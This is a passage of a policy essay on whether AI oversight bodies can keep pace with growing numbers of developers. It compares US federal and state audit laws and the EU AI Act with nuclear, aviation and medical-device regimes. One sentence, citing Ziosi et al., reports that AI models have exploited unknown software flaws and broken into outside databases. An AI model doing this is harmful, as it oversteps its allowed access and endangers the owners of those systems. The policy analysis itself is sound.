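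The federal testing center signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). This increase from two companies to five is the closest American AI oversight has come to the IAEA's problem of doing more work on a small budget. Because the center no longer publishes its research, outsiders can't easily tell whether its tests have become less thorough.

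The states first tried to require audits in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was about which models the law covered and had little to do with whether auditors could handle the work.

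The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly audit. The sponsors removed the clause before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version that largely followed California's SB 53, which had lost its own audit clause. Industry pressure and the wish to match California's rules seem to have mattered more than the lack of qualified auditors, though that may have helped opponents. A sudden rise in the number of developers can't explain the changes, because the bill covered only a few companies.

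The number of developers and regulators' capacity to oversee them have had more influence in the EU. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT became popular. In April 2025, the Commission suggested counting a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^22 FLOP to train. Three months later, it settled on 10^23, which excluded many smaller models. The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

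In November 2025, the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. The main reason it gave was that technical standards and other support were not ready. Demands for lighter rules from European companies and the American government probably contributed too.

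Audits returned to American proposals in 2026. In June, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives included mandatory third-party audits, according to EY (2026), and in July Illinois made them law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York as states that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois audits start in 2028, which gives auditors some time to prepare.

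The federal government was less open about its plans. In August 2026, major AI companies met officials to review a new voluntary framework for testing models before release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, adds that smaller labs were unhappy. Keeping the framework secret can work when half a dozen companies meet officials in person, but it leaves new developers unable to prepare for the tests.

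The number of leading companies hardly changed over these three years. Seven signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, and six signed the accord in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. Inflection, one of the original seven, largely left the field in 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

The evidence of danger did change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) notes that models have now exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Incidents like these, together with politics, explain the return of audits much better than the number of developers does. The large increase in developers has not happened yet, so the history of AI oversight so far is only a weak test of the fifth step.

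### Which responses worked

| Response | Where governments or regulators used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | The EU's higher compute threshold and revenue tests in American states | Fewer companies to oversee, but too early to judge the effect on safety |
| Tiers | Nuclear safeguards | Broad coverage on a nearly flat budget |
| Delegation | Aviation | Decades of good results, then a disastrous failure at Boeing |
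| Delay | Medical devices, the EU's AI rules and the Illinois audits | Devices stayed on sale under weaker rules, and the AI delays are too recent to judge |
| More money | Voluntary contributions to the IAEA | Helpful for equipment and projects, but unable to fill regular posts |

Tiered inspection has the best record. It lets the IAEA reduce routine work in cooperative countries and focus more on the others. AI regulators could similarly require fewer routine audits of developers that give auditors deeper access. But the IAEA can weigh and measure nuclear material before it decides to trust a country, and auditors have no equally reliable way to measure what a model can do.

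Delay helped with medical devices because the number of certifiers kept growing and manufacturers had to join the queue for certification. Otherwise, it would mostly have postponed the shortage of certifiers. Delay would be riskier for AI because a model released in the meantime could be far more capable than any that existed when the law passed.

According to the fifth step, a regime will change or fail, but these regimes tended to fail first and then change. Iraq's secret programme, the faulty implants and the two crashes led to bigger reforms than any backlog did. Waiting for a failure before reforming AI oversight is a bad approach if the first failure could involve a biological weapon.

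The older regimes also had much more time to prepare for new work. At its average growth rate from 2010 to 2023, the number of places under nuclear safeguards would take nearly 60 years to double. Countries with comprehensive agreements are supposed to send the IAEA design information as soon as they decide to build a facility, and a reactor usually takes years to build. In the earlier illustration of falling training costs, the number of actors able to afford a given AI capability doubled about every nine months, and none of them had to announce their plans.

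The number of notified bodies that certify medical devices grew from about 20 in 2021 to about 50 in 2025, or roughly 26% a year. This gives a rough idea of how quickly certifiers can multiply, although it counts organisations and not staff. The five developers at the start of the illustration would need 25 auditors. If the number of auditors grew at the same rate, there would be about 40 after two years, enough to audit eight of the 30 developers that would exist by then.
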